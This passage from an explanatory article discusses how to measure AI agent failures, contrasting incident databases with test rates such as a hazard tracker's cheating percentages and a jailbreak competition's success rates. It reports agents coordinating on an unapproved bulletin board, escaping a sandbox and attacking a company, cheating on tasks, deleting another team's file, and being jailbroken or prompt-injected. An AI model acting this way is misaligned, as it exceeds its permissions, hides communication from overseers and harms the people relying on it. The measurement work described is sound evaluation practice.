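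A count of incidents also doesn't show how many failures happened together. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have stayed isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents in the test also escaped their sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A database could record all of this as one incident, just as it could record one agent deleting one file. Rao and colleagues note that each public incident database uses its own criteria, so adding their totals means little.

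User reports cover more companies, but the total number of tasks is again unknown. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports from public posts, of which a language model rated 3.4% as severe and 41% as causing no real damage. If those reports came from a million agent tasks, about one task in 280 led to a report. If they came from a billion, about one in 280,000 did. The severity percentages may also not be representative of all failures, since people are probably more likely to post about a deleted database than a needless edit.

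### Test rates

Because the number of runs in a test is known, a test can measure how often a system fails. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheat on ordinary-looking tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

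Every model faced the same scenarios, so these rates allow a comparison between models that incident counts do not. OpenAI's newest model has the lowest cheating rate in the tracker, although OpenAI might look like the worst company by published incidents. These findings are consistent because most of the incidents involved earlier models and OpenAI chose to publish them.

Small differences in the tracker mean less. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, close to Gemini 4 Neon's score. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A retailer worried about instructions hidden in receipts should give that result more weight than the cheating rate.

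The 0.8% rate counts every scenario equally, however common it is in real work, so it is not a forecast of cheating on refunds. Even when the denominator is known, the rate depends on the unit counted. In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, participants broke through models' safeguards with 2.8% of their 5.7 million messages, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) succeeded at least once. The per-message rate is more relevant to a retailer that blocks accounts after a few suspicious messages, and the per-person rate to one that lets people keep trying.

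A retailer that knows how many requests its agents have handled can check its forecasts and incident counts against each other. Suppose a replay forecasts 10 wrongful payments per 100,000 requests. At 100,000 requests a day, the agents should make about 900 in 90 days. If staff have recorded only 90, either the forecast was ten times too high or nine in ten wrongful payments went unnoticed. Checking 50,000 past requests at random would usually show which, because staff should find about five wrongful payments if the forecast was right and none or one if it was too high. At a minute per request, that takes more than 800 hours, so most retailers would probably have an AI grader check the requests and staff check a smaller sample of the grader's decisions.
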